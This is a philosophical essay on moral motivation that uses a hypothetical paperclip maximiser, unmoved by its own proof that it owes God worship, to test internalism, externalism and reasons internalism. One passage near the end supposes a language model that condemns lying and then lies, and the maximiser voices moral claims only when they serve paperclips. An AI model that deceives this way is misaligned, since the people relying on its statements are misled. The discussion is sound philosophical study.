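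Richard Swinburne, whom they quote, starts from good manners. We ought to acknowledge the people we meet, perhaps with a smile or a handshake, and we surely have a duty to do so when they are our benefactors. How we acknowledge them should reflect what sort of individual they are and how they are related to us. Since God is the source of everything, Swinburne argues, only worship is an appropriate response. On this argument, the maximiser owes God a great deal, because God made the iron it uses for paperclips.

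Bayne and Nagasawa answer that creating someone may not benefit them, since a person God had not created would not exist to be worse off. They add that if existence were a benefit, we would have reason to bring as many people as possible into the world, which most of us find odd. This second argument is not very persuasive, because someone can think a present is a benefit without thinking everyone should give as many as possible. Their argument about people whose lives are full of anguish is better. We would call parents callous if they knowingly had a child who would live like that, so it is hard to see why the child should be grateful to God. Marilyn McCord Adams thought communion with God after death could make even such a life good on the whole, but this reply only helps those who believe in an afterlife.

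These objections may not apply to the maximiser. If getting what it wants counts as a benefit, and its creation led to more paperclips, then God has benefited it greatly. But owing someone gratitude doesn't mean owing them worship. We depend on our parents and friends and owe them thanks, but few people think we should worship them. A theist can reply that we depend on God in a deeper way, since he keeps us in existence from one moment to the next. That would explain why we should be more grateful to him than to anyone else, but not why we should revere him as holy.

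Perhaps God deserves worship for what he is and not for what he has done, which suits a case about a righteous God. Bayne and Nagasawa object that most of us know people who are morally better than we are, and we think we should follow their example, not worship them. Choo (2022) helps to answer this in *Can a worship-worthy agent command others to worship it?* by pointing out that a fool may be a vastly better man than Hitler without deserving Hitler's worship. Many theists accordingly hold that only a being with no imperfections deserves worship, however far others surpass us. Our attitude to better people is therefore a poor guide to what we would owe a perfect being. But it is still unclear why perfection should oblige anyone to worship. A perfect performance of a sonata deserves the highest admiration, but someone who stays at home that evening has not wronged the pianist.

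Bayne and Nagasawa think holiness is the most attractive version of this approach, since worship seems the proper response to what is holy. But they find holiness mysterious, and point out that believers describe some people as holy without thinking that anyone must worship them. They add that if there were two perfect beings, we would presumably owe worship to both, and the two would owe worship to each other, which most monotheists would not accept. This result is compatible with the worship case, which doesn't require God to be the only being who deserves worship.

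Augustine suggests a different ground for worship when he writes that our hearts are restless until they rest in God. If so, perhaps we ought to worship for much the same reason that we ought to eat well and exercise. Bayne and Nagasawa reply that real worship should not come from self-interest. If I have offended Sarah, I may feel better after I apologise, but I should apologise to repair the friendship. Augustine's thought would not give the maximiser a duty anyway, since only turning everything into paperclips would satisfy it.

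A theist could also say that we owe God worship and that there is no further explanation. Bayne and Nagasawa find this unsatisfying, because whenever we owe someone praise or thanks, something about that person explains why. It would also be unclear how anyone could discover a duty that has no grounds, and the third stipulation says that the maximiser has discovered this duty. Bayne and Nagasawa admit that a theist might know that we owe God worship without knowing why, and they do not claim to have shown that there is no such duty.

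In *Why there is no obligation to love God*, Bell and Renz argue that there is no such duty. They hold that a person has an obligation only where someone else has a right, and that others may enforce an obligation by interference or punishment. Much bad behaviour breaches no obligation of this kind. A man who lets a door slam in a stranger's face is rude, but nobody may imprison him for it. They mention a lawyer who was stopped for speeding, saw another car kill the police officer writing his ticket, and promptly mocked the officer online. In their view, the lawyer behaved loathsomely but violated nobody's rights. Philosophers call such acts suberogatory, which means bad but permissible.

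Bell and Renz argue that God has no right to our love or worship, even if we owe him our existence and will be miserable without him. They compare God to Abby, who loves Olivia and would make her happy for the rest of her life. Olivia may still turn Abby down, because nobody has a right to another person's intimacy.

This seems right about love, but the argument is weaker for worship. Olivia would have to share her life with Abby, whereas people can show deep respect for someone they will never know. A court can require everyone to stand when the judge comes in without forcing them into an intimate relationship with the judge. Bell and Renz also use "obligation" more narrowly than most people do. They agree that the man ought to hold the door, so they could agree that the maximiser ought to worship in the sense that its refusal reflects badly on it. They would deny only that it *owes* God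 worship as one owes a debt. If they are right, we can weaken the second stipulation, and the maximiser will know that it is behaving badly without knowing that it is violating a duty.

### Worship and moral autonomy

Rachels thinks that no being could be worthy of worship, and he turns this into an argument against the existence of God:

1. Nothing counts as God unless it deserves worship.
2. Nothing can deserve worship, because worshippers have to stop acting as autonomous moral agents.
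3. So there is no God.

Rachels defines an autonomous moral agent as someone who does what she, on reflection, believes to be right. She may take advice, and may even follow it blindly when she lacks the time or knowledge to judge for herself, but she may not make a general policy of doing whatever someone else says. Rachels thinks a worshipper adopts this policy toward God. Abraham, for example, builds the altar when God tells him to sacrifice Isaac. A worshipper has this policy even if God is content to let people follow their consciences, because she is committed to setting hers aside if he ever asks.

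The obvious reply is that a perfectly good God would never ask anyone to do wrong, so a worshipper who obeys him only does what she should do anyway. Rachels answers that we can't know a being is God until we have checked that he is perfectly good, which requires judging whether his commands are right. If a command seems wrong by our own best judgement, we have good reason to doubt that whoever gave it is God.

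Choo accepts that the worshipper has to judge for herself whether a being deserves worship, and he thinks this preserves her autonomy. Once she has decided that a being deserves worship, she has also decided that it knows more about morality than she does. If it commands something she had thought wrong, she will change her mind and act on her new belief, so she never does what she thinks is wrong.

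In *Moral Autonomy and Unconditional Submission to God*, Ruloff (2025) takes Choo to rely on an analogy with experts and argues that the analogy fails. When Smith's doctor tells him to stop smoking, Smith can ask why and expect an answer. He can also get a second opinion or file a complaint. A worshipper who submits unconditionally gives up the right to demand reasons, so in Ruloff's view her submission amounts to slavish servitude, even if she first decided for herself that God deserves it.

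Ruloff is right that we defer to doctors only conditionally. But one reason for the conditions is that doctors make mistakes, and a perfectly good and wise being would not. The worshipper could still have mistaken some other being for God, and a command to kill her son should make her suspect that she has. A sensible worshipper will stay open to that suspicion, so her obedience has a limit. Rachels would say that she is not really worshipping. But Choo sums up worship as involving gratitude, praise, awe, reverence, love and the belief that the being is maximally great, and someone could have all of these attitudes without promising to obey every possible command. The worship case can use this weaker notion because it assumes only that the maximiser owes God an hour of reverence.

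Rachels's argument oddly implies that, even on his own notion of worship, the maximiser could submit to God without losing any autonomy of the kind he wants to protect. He says that a moral agent's first commitment is to do what she believes is right. The maximiser's first commitment is to paperclips, so it has no role as a moral agent to abandon. But this hardly rescues the second stipulation, because a being who deserved worship only from agents without a conscience would fall short of being God.

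### Kneeling without reverence

Suppose the maximiser kneels, sings hymns and recites the liturgy for years, only to obtain 5,000 paperclips. According to Choo, worship consists of a certain state of mind and an act that expresses it, and without the state of mind the act is not genuine worship. If so, the maximiser has not met any of its obligation to worship.

Rachels reaches the same conclusion for a different reason. He separates the ceremony of a ritual from its point. A queen makes someone a prince by putting a crown on his head, but she could break an egg into his palm instead if that were the custom. The point is for him to take on the role of prince and its duties. Rachels thinks the point of worship is to accept the role of God's child and all that it involves. The maximiser accepts roles only as a means to paperclips, so its kneeling is the ceremony of worship without the point.

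The duty to worship requires the right attitude, which makes it more demanding than a duty to attend church on Sundays, which the maximiser could fulfil by turning up. But even if we replaced worship in the case with a duty like church attendance, the maximiser would still refuse to spend the hour.

A God who can read minds would not reward insincere worship, so a maximiser that only went through the motions would gain nothing. If he rewards sincere worship, the maximiser might try to become sincere. Choo cites a case from the philosopher Martijn Blaauw in which someone goes through the motions of worship and eventually becomes sincere. A maximiser that could rewrite itself might manage this in a second, and it would do so if the expected reward outweighed the paperclips it would lose by caring about something else. It would then revere God, but it would no longer be a pure paperclip maximiser.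 Without a reward, it has no reason by its own standard to make the change.

Campbell Brown and Yujin Nagasawa argue that a divine command could not directly produce genuine worship. If I wash the dishes because my parents told me to, the dishes get clean. But I can't be genuinely grateful to someone solely because he ordered me to be. Choo replies that parents often tell children to be kind to their sisters, hoping the children will come to be kind out of love. A command to worship could likewise encourage people to worship for the right reasons. He adds that the command plausibly applies only to people who can already be moved by those reasons.

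If the duty has the same limit as the command, the maximiser is exempt and the second stipulation is false. But a duty need not depend on a command. We might think an ungrateful man still owes his rescuer thanks, even if he is so selfish that no appeal could move him. This may not be true of an agent that could never be moved at all, but that question applies to duties in general, not just worship.

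### Which stipulation to reject

If the five stipulations are coherent, an agent can know exactly what it owes, reason without error and still not care at all. The maximiser's moral ideal would then include worship, both as a standard it accepts and as a standard that binds it, but it would go on pursuing paperclips. No further moral argument would change what it does, because it already agrees with the conclusion. Whether the duty gives it a reason to worship would still be an open question.

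Atheists reject the first stipulation, and Rachels gives them an argument for doing so. They can still use the case if they replace worship with a duty they accept, such as keeping a promise. Bell and Renz reject the second stipulation, at least if owing worship means that God has a right to it. Anyone who rejects moral realism also rejects the second stipulation. Some philosophers hold that an agent has reason to do only what is suitably connected to its own desires. They can accept the second stipulation if it states only a moral rule, but not if it implies that the maximiser has a reason to worship.

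Motivational internalists object to combining the third and fourth stipulations. They say that a maximiser that sincerely made the judgement would be moved by something besides paperclips. Philosophers who think that agency itself commits an agent to morality are likely to object to the fourth stipulation on its own, because they think no rational agent could have paperclips as its only basic commitment. A motivational externalist who believes in God and in a duty to worship him can accept all five stipulations.

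## Can an agent judge that it ought to do something and not be moved at all?

Motivational internalists reject the worship case because they think a sincere moral judgement always brings some motivation. *Motivational internalism and folk intuitions* (Björnsson, Eriksson and colleagues, 2014) gives an everyday example that makes this plausible. You argue with a friend about whether people like the two of you ought to give money to charity, and she eventually agrees, but she turns out to have no inclination to give even the smallest amount. You would probably wonder whether she had really agreed.

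Simple internalism holds that anyone who judges that they ought to do something is always motivated to do it, though perhaps very weakly. A man who thinks he ought to visit his mother but watches football instead is not a counterexample if he felt even a slight desire to visit her. To find out whether someone has any moral motivation at all, we need a choice in which doing right requires no sacrifice. Björnsson and colleagues describe a woman who has to pick one of two identical phones at the same price. The cashier tells her that if she takes the left one, $20 will go to starving children in Sudan. Anyone who cared about the children at all would take the left one.

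To apply the same test to the maximiser, suppose a power cut closes its factory for an hour, so it would lose no paperclips by worshipping. If it valued an hour of worship at even a thousandth of a paperclip, it would worship. A pure maximiser would be indifferent, because it expects no paperclips either way. An amoralist makes moral judgements but is just as indifferent to acting on them. Motivational externalists think amoralists are possible, while simple internalism rules them out.

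### When people change their minds

Michael Smith's argument for internalism, in *The Moral Problem* (1994), starts from what happens when people change their moral views. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) illustrates it with Jones, who thinks abortion is wrong, joins protests outside a clinic and tries to talk women out of having abortions. Then Thomson convinces her that abortion is permissible. We would expect Jones to stop protesting, at least if she is a good and strong-willed person. Smith thinks internalism explains this easily because, on that view, a change of judgement brings a change of motivation.

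An externalist has to explain why good people are moved by their moral judgements by appealing to some additional desire. Smith argues that the only desire that could explain this is a desire to do the right thing, whatever that turns out to be. On that account, a good woman helps her friend because helping is right and she wants to do what is right. Smith objects that good people care directly about their friends, and about justice and equality. He calls caring only about doing what one believes to be right "a fetish or moral vice".

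Externalists have several replies. A good person can want to do what is right and also care directly about her friends. David Copp suggests that she might be disposed to want whatever she judges right, without having any general desire to do right. Sigrún Svavarsdóttir thinks good people do have a general desire to be moral, but that it works mainly by producing other desires. If a woman judges that she ought to help a stranger, her desire to be moral leads her to want to help him, and this new desire can outlast the one that produced it. Similarly, someone who takes up running for her health can come to love running.

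Wanting to do the right thing, whatever it is, also seems admirable in someone who doesn't yet know what is right. A doctor who can't decide whether to tell a dying man the truth may lie awake because she wants to do the right thing. Her concerns for his comfort and for honesty conflict, and neither explains why she keeps looking for the answer. Smith's charge of fetishism therefore seems too strong, although he is right that it would be odd to have no other moral concern.

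Even if Smith's argument succeeded, it would not settle the maximiser's case, because its premise is about good and strong-willed people and the maximiser is not good. It kept working when it found the proof that it owed God an hour of worship. An externalist will say it made the judgement but lacks the desire to be moral, while a simple internalist will say it never made the judgement. Both can agree that a good person would have stopped work.

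### Patrick and the amoralist

David Brink, in *Moral Realism and the Foundations of Ethics* (1989), treats the amoralist as a traditional kind of sceptic. Unlike sceptics who doubt that there are any moral facts, the amoralist accepts that there are and asks why he should care. Brink thinks we can imagine such a person, and that we don't take his question seriously if our theory rules him out. He also explains why we rarely meet one. If sympathy is a deep and common feature of human psychology, as Hume believed, then most people will want to do much of what they think morality requires, though nothing about moral judgement itself guarantees that they will. The maximiser has no sympathy, so on Brink's view we should expect it to be indifferent.

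Svavarsdóttir's example is a man called Patrick. His acquaintance Virginia is willing to risk her social position to help victims of political oppression, and she urges him to help too. Patrick agrees with everything she says about what morality requires but tells her that he just doesn't care. An internalist could say that he is insincere, or that he has a moral motive too weak ever to show in his conduct. Svavarsdóttir finds it more plausible that he means what he says. Her main argument, as Wallace explains in the Brown Electronic Article Review Service, is that the burden of proof falls on anyone who rules out an explanation that is not obviously false. Internalists rule out the possibility that Patrick judges sincerely and is not moved, whereas externalists leave all three explanations open.

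Another contributor to the Brown Electronic Article Review Service replies that we should judge theories by how much they explain overall, not piecemeal. That is fair, since good theories often exclude possibilities that looked open beforehand. For example, nobody thinks chemistry needs a special argument to deny that lead might turn into gold in a particular oven. But chemistry has earned this through its successes. Internalism's chief success is supposed to be explaining why people's motives follow their judgements, and externalists can explain that too. John Skorupski, writing in the same service, suggests that Patrick might simply be teasing Virginia.

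The maximiser is in one respect a cleaner example than Patrick, because we stipulate everything it wants, so nobody can suspect it of having a hidden moral motive. But Patrick is an ordinary man who uses moral words as other people do, and the question is what motivates him. For the maximiser, we have to ask whether it makes moral judgements. We cannot simply stipulate that it does, since an internalist will say that we have described something impossible, like a married bachelor.

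### Judging and reporting

Hare would say the maximiser uses "ought" in inverted commas. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an unrepentant criminal who wants a lighter sentence and tells the judge in a remorseful tone that he knows what he did was "wrong". If the maximiser likewise means only that other people call worship a duty, it is reporting a moral judgement without making one.

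The usual externalist reply is that an amoralist can disagree with everyone around him. Suppose the maximiser lives among atheists and is the first to discover the proof that God exists and deserves worship. When it judges that God deserves worship, it can't be reporting what other people think, because nobody else thinks so. A maximiser could even have a practical motive for making such discoveries. If true moral views tend to become widely accepted, it would study ethics to forecast what people will believe in a hundred years and how they will then treat paperclip factories.

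Hare's defender can answer that the maximiser is reporting what moral beings *would* judge if they saw the proof. Will Sawin discusses definitions of this kind in his forum essay *A Defense of Naive Metaethics*, where he imagines an AI that wants to know what Bob means by "water". The AI might use the rule that a substance is water, in Bob's language, if and only if Bob would decide that it is water given all the time and intelligence he wants. The rule is true, but it isn't what Bob means. If Bob himself applied it to a glass of clear liquid, he would have to ask what he would decide, which would depend on what he would decide, and so on forever.

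Moral beings likewise can't mean by "I ought to worship" that they would judge that they ought to worship. If that is what the maximiser means, its concept differs from theirs, even if its verdicts always match theirs. But it might be able to reason from what moral judges would say to what it ought to do. Wei Dai, in a comment on Sawin's essay, imagines a procedure that works out the trillionth digit of pi, and points out that "the trillionth digit of pi" does not mean "whatever the procedure outputs". Still, someone who trusts the procedure and sees it output 7 can conclude that the digit *is* 7, which is a belief about pi. Similarly, a maximiser that knows ideal moral judges would say it ought to worship, and knows they would be right, could conclude that it ought to worship. If it understands what "ought" means, it would then be making a judgment and not only reporting theirs.

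Smith doubts that an amoralist does understand this, and he compares the amoralist to a woman blind since birth. She wears a device that lets her feel through her skin how surfaces reflect light, so she calls tomatoes red and grass green as reliably as sighted people do. Philosophers would disagree about whether she has mastered the word "red", because some think mastery requires the capacity to have the right visual experiences in the right conditions. Smith argues that her reliability cannot settle the matter, since both sides accept it. By the same reasoning, the maximiser might apply "ought" perfectly and still lack the concept. Smith thinks the most we can say for amoralists is that they try to make moral judgements and fail.

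The comparison is a good reply to anyone who thinks that using a word reliably is enough to grasp the concept, but it doesn't show that amoralists fail to make moral judgements. Most of us would probably say the blind woman knows the tomato is red, though she doesn't know what red looks like. If so, we could say the maximiser knows it ought to worship, though it doesn't know what feeling obliged is like. An internalist needs a further reason to think that motivation is essential to moral concepts.

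Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, argues that current language models produce text that looks like moral judgement by predicting the next word, and cannot work out for themselves which principles they should follow. Lu offers no test of this, and predicting words doesn't obviously exclude reasoning, because predicting the next line of a proof may require working out the proof. Lu also holds that an AI has an ethics of its own only if it intends to do what is right, so a maximiser that knew every moral truth but lacked this intention would have none by definition. One possible test is to compare a model's moral verdicts with what it does when it can act. But if a model condemned lying and then lied, it might be an amoralist, it might only have reported what its trainers approve of, or another aim might have outweighed its moral motive. Consistent conduct wouldn't settle the question either,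 because training might have shaped the verdicts and the conduct separately.

The maximiser says "I ought to worship" only when it expects saying so to increase the number of paperclips, so the statement is no evidence that it judges that it ought to worship. To find out whether it does, we would have to look at how it reasons.

### The last step before acting

Sawin's essay suggests why motivation might be essential. Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote *Pluralistic Moral Reductionism*, had said that he quickly loses interest in an "ought" claim if it isn't about the world as it is. Sawin replies that Muehlhauser sees something, thinks about it and then decides what to do, and can put every step into words. He would express the last step by saying "I ought to do this", and Sawin thinks it would be odd for him to take an interest in every step except that one. Sawin concludes that such claims mean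 something that no description of the physical world captures.

If "ought" is the name for the last step before acting, the maximiser that keeps the borrowed wire because its neighbour is about to move abroad would express that step as "I ought to keep the wire". Suppose it also has a state that it would express as "I ought to return the wire", but which is not a step in any of its decisions. If Sawin is right about what "ought" is for, "ought" seems to be the wrong word for that state.

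This argument is the best reason to doubt that the maximiser makes moral judgements, but it has gaps. People judge that Brutus ought not to have stabbed Caesar, though none of their decisions depends on it. A defender can reply that those people also use "ought" when deciding what to do themselves, and that this use gives the word its meaning. The more serious difficulty is that Sawin's last step is a verdict about what to do all things considered. Someone can think that morally he ought to keep a promise and still conclude that he had better break it. For most people, a moral judgement is one of the considerations that come before the last step, so a judgement can be moral without being that step.

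The maximiser's belief that it owes God worship isn't even one of the considerations it weighs when deciding what to do. But the belief can still play a large part in its reasoning. From its belief that every agent owes God worship, the maximiser can infer that a rival maximiser owes it too, and that both did wrong last Sunday. If it finds a mistake in the proof, it will withdraw all three conclusions. This looks very much like a belief with a moral subject. An externalist will say that its subject is enough to make it a moral judgement, while an internalist will say that a moral judgement has to do more than produce further beliefs. It is a separate question whether this belief amounts to a belief that the maximiser has a reason to worship.

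Some internalists go further and deny that moral judgements are beliefs at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version of their argument from Russ Shafer-Landau, who rejects it:

1. Anyone who sincerely judges an action right has some motivation to do it.
2. Beliefs by themselves neither motivate nor produce anything that does.
3. So moral judgements are not beliefs.

The second premise is the Humean theory of motivation. Its defenders point out that beliefs and desires differ in their direction of fit. If I find no milk in the fridge, I should drop my belief that there is some, but I needn't drop my desire for there to be some, and may go out and buy it. Opponents such as John McDowell think that a moral belief can move someone who had no relevant desire beforehand.

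If McDowell is right about the maximiser, learning that it ought to worship would give it a new motive, and the fourth stipulation of the worship case would stop being true. But the maximiser's decision procedure makes the second premise true of it. A new belief changes the probabilities it uses to estimate the number of paperclips, but never makes it count anything else. If the first premise is also true, the maximiser has no moral beliefs, and so knows nothing about what it ought to do. The worship case therefore depends on whether we should accept the first premise, simple internalism.

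### Weaker forms of internalism

Few internalists now defend simple internalism, because people sometimes lose their motivation but keep their moral views. A severely depressed man may still think he ought to look after his children, yet feel no motivation to do it. Conditional internalism says that a moral judgement necessarily motivates anyone who meets some further condition. Smith says the person must be practically rational, and James Dreier says they must be psychologically normal.

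If practical rationality means being good at working out and taking the means to one's ends, the maximiser is as rational as any agent could be, so it can't judge that it ought to worship without being moved. But Smith means more than this. He thinks that a judgement about what is right is about what we would want ourselves to do if we were fully rational. A maximiser that judged it right to worship would be judging that a fully rational version of itself would want it to worship. Its indifference would be irrational by its own standards, like the depressed man's, so Smith could allow that it makes the judgement without being moved. Adina Roskies, a philosopher who also works on neuroscience, objects that if being practically rational just means wanting to do what one judges best, conditional internalism is true by definition and we learn nothing from it about moral judgement.

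Dreier's condition is easier to apply but gives an odd result. The maximiser is very abnormal by human standards, so the condition would allow it to make moral judgements without being motivated by them, but it functions perfectly by the standards of maximisers, and then the condition rules this out. It is hard to see why its ability to make moral judgements should depend on which standard we choose.

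Deferred internalists accept that a moral judgement may not motivate the person who makes it, as long as it is suitably connected to other moral judgements that do motivate, such as the person's own earlier ones. For example, a woman might spend twenty years helping the sick and poor because she thinks she ought to, then decide she has done enough and lose all motivation to continue. She still thinks she ought to continue, and she isn't depressed. On this view, her judgement is still a moral one because her earlier ones motivated her. The maximiser has no earlier moral judgements that motivated it.

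Communal internalists, such as Jon Tresan, hold that a person can make a moral judgement only as a member of a society in which moral judgements generally motivate. On this view, one member can judge that he ought to do something and not be moved at all. Similarly, a cheque that the bank will never honour is still a cheque, but it would be only a piece of paper with numbers on it if no bank had ever honoured one.

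A single maximiser could therefore make moral judgements if it lived among people, learned moral words from them and used those words as they do. It would join in only when there were paperclips to gain, which might cast doubt on its membership of their community, but many human members also join in for what they can get. In a world that had only ever contained maximisers, none of them could make a moral judgement, however good their arguments were. But if a righteous God exists, even that world contains a being who is moved by what is right, and communal internalists would have to decide whether he and the maximisers form a community.

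Communal internalists would also have to say whether the maximiser could still make moral judgements after all the people died. It would be strange if it stopped making them when nothing had changed in how it reasons about its duties. They can avoid this result by counting past members of the community.

| View | One maximiser among people | A world that has only ever had maximisers |
|---|---|---|
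| Simple internalism | It makes no moral judgements | None of them makes any |
| Internalism conditional on practical rationality | It can make them only if its indifference is irrational | The same is true of each of them |
| Communal internalism | It can make them if it belongs to the community | None of them can |
| Motivational externalism | It can make them | All of them can |

### What people say about amoralists

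Both sides often claim that ordinary people agree with them, and several psychologists and philosophers have tested this. Shaun Nichols told 26 undergraduates about John, a psychopathic criminal of normal intelligence who has hurt and killed people for their money. John says he knows that hurting others is wrong but doesn't care. When Nichols asked whether John *really understands* that it is wrong, 85 per cent said yes.

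Björnsson and colleagues put the same question to 93 people online, and only 48 per cent said yes, so the original result may support externalism less than it seems to. They also point out that, for all the story says, John might have a little moral motivation and want the money more. Moreover, internalism is a claim about what a person believes, and someone might understand that an act is wrong without believing it, as one might understand a foreign custom.

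In *Is Moral Internalism Supported by Folk Intuitions?*, Strandberg and Björklund asked 176 people, mostly students, about a woman who watches a television programme about famine. They specified that she had no motivation, "not to any extent", to give money, and asked whether it *could be the case* that she thinks she is morally required to give some. Seventy-six per cent said yes. The figure was 79 per cent both when the story added that she was mentally healthy and when it added that she was deeply depressed. This is awkward for conditional internalists, who should expect many more people to say yes about the depressed woman than about the healthy one.

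Only 42 per cent said yes when the woman was a psychopath. Strandberg and Björklund suspect that many people think psychopaths cannot make moral judgements at all, because they cannot empathise. If so, those people might say the same about the maximiser, for a reason unrelated to motivation. In a further study, Strandberg and Björklund described a whole society whose members classify some actions as morally required but are never motivated to perform them. Eighty-one per cent of participants said these people could really think the actions were required, which counts against communal internalism.

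Strandberg and Björklund also worked with Björnsson on the later study, which reached a rather different conclusion. When asked what "could be the case", people may take the phrase to mean "for all we know", so the later study asked whether the woman in the phone shop actually understands, or actually believes, that it is wrong not to take the left phone. The stories differed in why this thought didn't lead her to take the left phone. In one story, used as a check, she felt a pull towards it but chose the other phone because she preferred its colour.

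| Why she doesn't act on the thought | "She understands that it is wrong" | "She believes that it is wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| She is torn, but prefers the other phone | 85% | 80% |
| A personal crisis has left her listless | 81% | 70% |
| She is a psychopath | 76% | 46% |
| The story gives no reason | 55% | 36% |
| She calls things "wrong" only because others do | 51% | 45% |

Björnsson and colleagues conclude that most people assume that moral beliefs motivate, and make exceptions when they can see what has gone wrong. When the woman was a psychopath, 46 per cent of people said that she believes it is wrong. About as many said so when she was only copying other people's use of the word. Björnsson and colleagues put little weight on the first result because copying others is not really making a moral judgement.

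Another of their results is more favourable to externalists. When they asked whether the woman *herself thinks* it is wrong, 49 per cent said yes about the psychopath and only 20 per cent about the woman who copies others. So many people seem to distinguish an amoralist from someone who speaks in inverted commas. The wording of the stories may also have tilted the answers toward internalism, because the psychopath "classifies" actions using expressions like "morally wrong", which sounds more like applying a label than holding a conviction.

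Even clearer answers would show only how people use words like "believe" about other human beings. Philosophers have thought about the question for longer and disagree about as much. In an early PhilPapers survey of 102 specialists in metaethics, 45 accepted or leaned toward internalism and 37 toward externalism. The other 20 were undecided or gave another answer.

### Patients with frontal damage

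Roskies (2003), in *Are ethical judgments intrinsically motivational?*, argues that there are real amoralists. Her examples are patients with damage to the ventromedial cortex, at the front of the brain, whom she calls a "walking counterexample" to internalism. They do well on tests of intelligence and reasoning and give normal answers to moral questions, but they often fail to act on those answers. Most people sweat slightly when they see something emotionally charged, which briefly makes their skin conduct electricity better. These patients don't show this response, and Roskies takes its absence as evidence that their moral judgements don't motivate them.

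Critics have disputed almost every part of this argument. Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine argue that the patients do have moral motivation, or that they use moral words only in an "inverted commas" sense, to report what other people call right or wrong. Michael Cholbi doubts that they have moral beliefs. In *Patients With Ventromedial Frontal Damage Have Moral Beliefs*, Roskies (2006) replies that Cholbi cannot explain how the patients behave unless he grants that they have such beliefs. Her case seems stronger for the patients' beliefs than for their lack of motivation. A person who reasons normally about morality and gives the usual answers probably has some moral beliefs. But the absence of a skin-conductance response is weak evidence that someone has no motivation at all, since most people can do a minor duty, such as returning a library book, without sweating.

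The patients would be an imperfect model for the maximiser even if they had no moral motivation at all. People who suffer this damage as adults learned what "ought" means while their moral judgements still moved them, so a deferred internalist can say that their present judgements count as moral because their earlier ones motivated them. The maximiser has only ever wanted paperclips, so if it makes moral judgements, it must have learned to make them without ever caring about what they require.

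## Does the duty give the paperclip maximiser a reason to act?

Suppose the motivational externalists are right, and the maximiser sincerely judges that it ought to worship God but isn't motivated to. It asks a priest what reason it has to stop work to worship. The priest could repeat the proof that it owes God an hour of worship, but the maximiser already accepts that proof. It is asking whether owing God worship gives an agent that wants only paperclips a reason to worship.

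The question is hard because three plausible claims conflict:

1. The duty to worship applies to the maximiser, whatever it wants.
2. Anyone who has a duty to do something has a normative reason to do it.
3. An agent has a normative reason to do something only if doing it is suitably connected to what the agent already wants, or would want after sound deliberation.

The third claim is reasons internalism, which concerns reasons, whereas motivational internalism concerns moral judgements. Everyday examples support it. If one child wants chocolate ice cream and another wants strawberry, they have reasons to buy different flavours, apparently because their desires differ. But the claim conflicts with the first two, which together imply that the maximiser has a reason to worship. If reasons internalism is true, it has no such reason, because worship doesn't help it make paperclips. According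 to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this conflict has driven much of moral philosophy since the 1940s. The encyclopedia's example is Hitler, who presumably did wrong in ordering genocide even if it served some of his desires and frustrated none.

Gilbert Harman rejects the first claim. In "Moral Relativism Defended" (1975), he imagines beings from outer space who have no concern for human life. We would fight them as dreadful enemies, but he thinks it would be odd to say that they ought not to attack us. J. L. Mackie and Richard Joyce go further and hold that nobody has any moral duties, because moral claims presuppose reasons that do not depend on desires and there are no such reasons. In the early 1970s, Philippa Foot rejected the second claim. Moral realists such as Derek Parfit, Russ Shafer-Landau and David Enoch reject the third.

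| View | Claim it gives up | Does the maximiser have a duty to worship? | Does it have a reason to? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harman's relativism | Duties apply whatever the agent wants | No | No |
| Mackie's and Joyce's error theory | Duties apply whatever the agent wants | No, and nor does anyone else | No |
| Foot's view in 1972 | A duty always gives a reason | Yes | No |
| Realism about reasons | Reasons depend on what the agent wants | Yes | Yes |

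Some internalists hope to keep all three claims. Michael Smith thinks that all agents would come to share the same desires if they had full information and resolved the conflicts among their initial desires. But the maximiser has only one final goal, so it has no conflicts to resolve, and more information would only help it make more paperclips. Joyce objects that the desires agents end up with must depend on the ones they start with. Mark Schroeder suggests that some actions would serve any desire, so everyone has a reason to perform them. According to the encyclopedia, this probably doesn't cover promises to people who are powerless to retaliate. The maximiser confirms this when it keeps the wire once its neighbour is moving abroad. Worship also serves no desire that the maximiser has. Christine Korsgaard looks instead for reasons that agents have simply because they are agents.

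### Owen Wingrave and the cruel husband

The best-known argument for reasons internalism comes from Bernard Williams's *Internal and External Reasons* (1979). Williams starts from the agent's "subjective motivational set", which contains desires, loyalties, projects, emotional reactions and dispositions to value things. An agent has an internal reason to do something if sound deliberation starting from this set could motivate the agent to do it.

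Sound deliberation includes more than finding means to ends. It can also involve working out how to fit two aims into one day, or imagining an outcome vividly enough to stop wanting it. It also corrects mistakes. Williams says that a man who wants a gin and tonic has no reason to mix petrol with tonic and drink it, even if he thinks the petrol is gin.

An external reason would be one that an agent has even though no such deliberation could lead to it. Williams's example is Owen Wingrave, from a story by Henry James. Owen's family insist that he should join the army, because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and nothing he cares about would lead him, on reflection, to enlist. His family still think there is a reason for him to do so. Williams argues against them roughly as follows:

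1. If the family tradition is a reason for Owen to enlist, he could enlist for that reason, and it would then help to explain why he enlisted.
2. Only something that motivates Owen can explain what he intentionally does. The family think their claim is true even while he has no motivation to enlist, so its truth alone could not explain his enlisting.
3. His *believing* the claim could explain it. But a man who believes that family honour gives him reasons already has a disposition to act on it, and so has an internal reason. An external reason has to show up in how Owen comes to believe the claim.
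4. A stirring speech might win him over, but a defender of external reasons needs him to acquire the belief, and the motivation with it, by deliberating correctly.
5. Deliberation has to start from something he already cares about. If any of his concerns led to enlisting, he had an internal reason all along. If none does, he has nowhere to start.
6. So claims about external reasons are very probably false.

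Williams later gave the less comfortable example of a man who treats his wife badly. We tell him he has a reason to be nicer to her, and he answers that he doesn't care. If nothing in his motivational set could lead him to care, Williams thinks we may call him selfish, brutal and much else, but we can't truly say that he has a reason to be nicer. Williams considers it "bluff" to add that the man is being irrational.

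When we tell a real husband that he has a reason to be kinder, we are often also hoping that he has some affection left, since we seldom know everything he cares about. Williams thought blame could even create a reason. Most people want to be respected, so our contempt may give the husband a reason he didn't have before. The maximiser has no hidden affection to appeal to, and it would mind the priest's contempt only if that contempt led to fewer paperclips.

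Williams finds it plausible that believing one has a reason is motivating. If he is right, a maximiser that remains unmoved does not believe it has a reason to worship. But Williams leaves open whether "he ought to" and "there is a reason for him to" are equivalent, so the maximiser might still believe that it ought to worship. Its answer to the priest would then be consistent.

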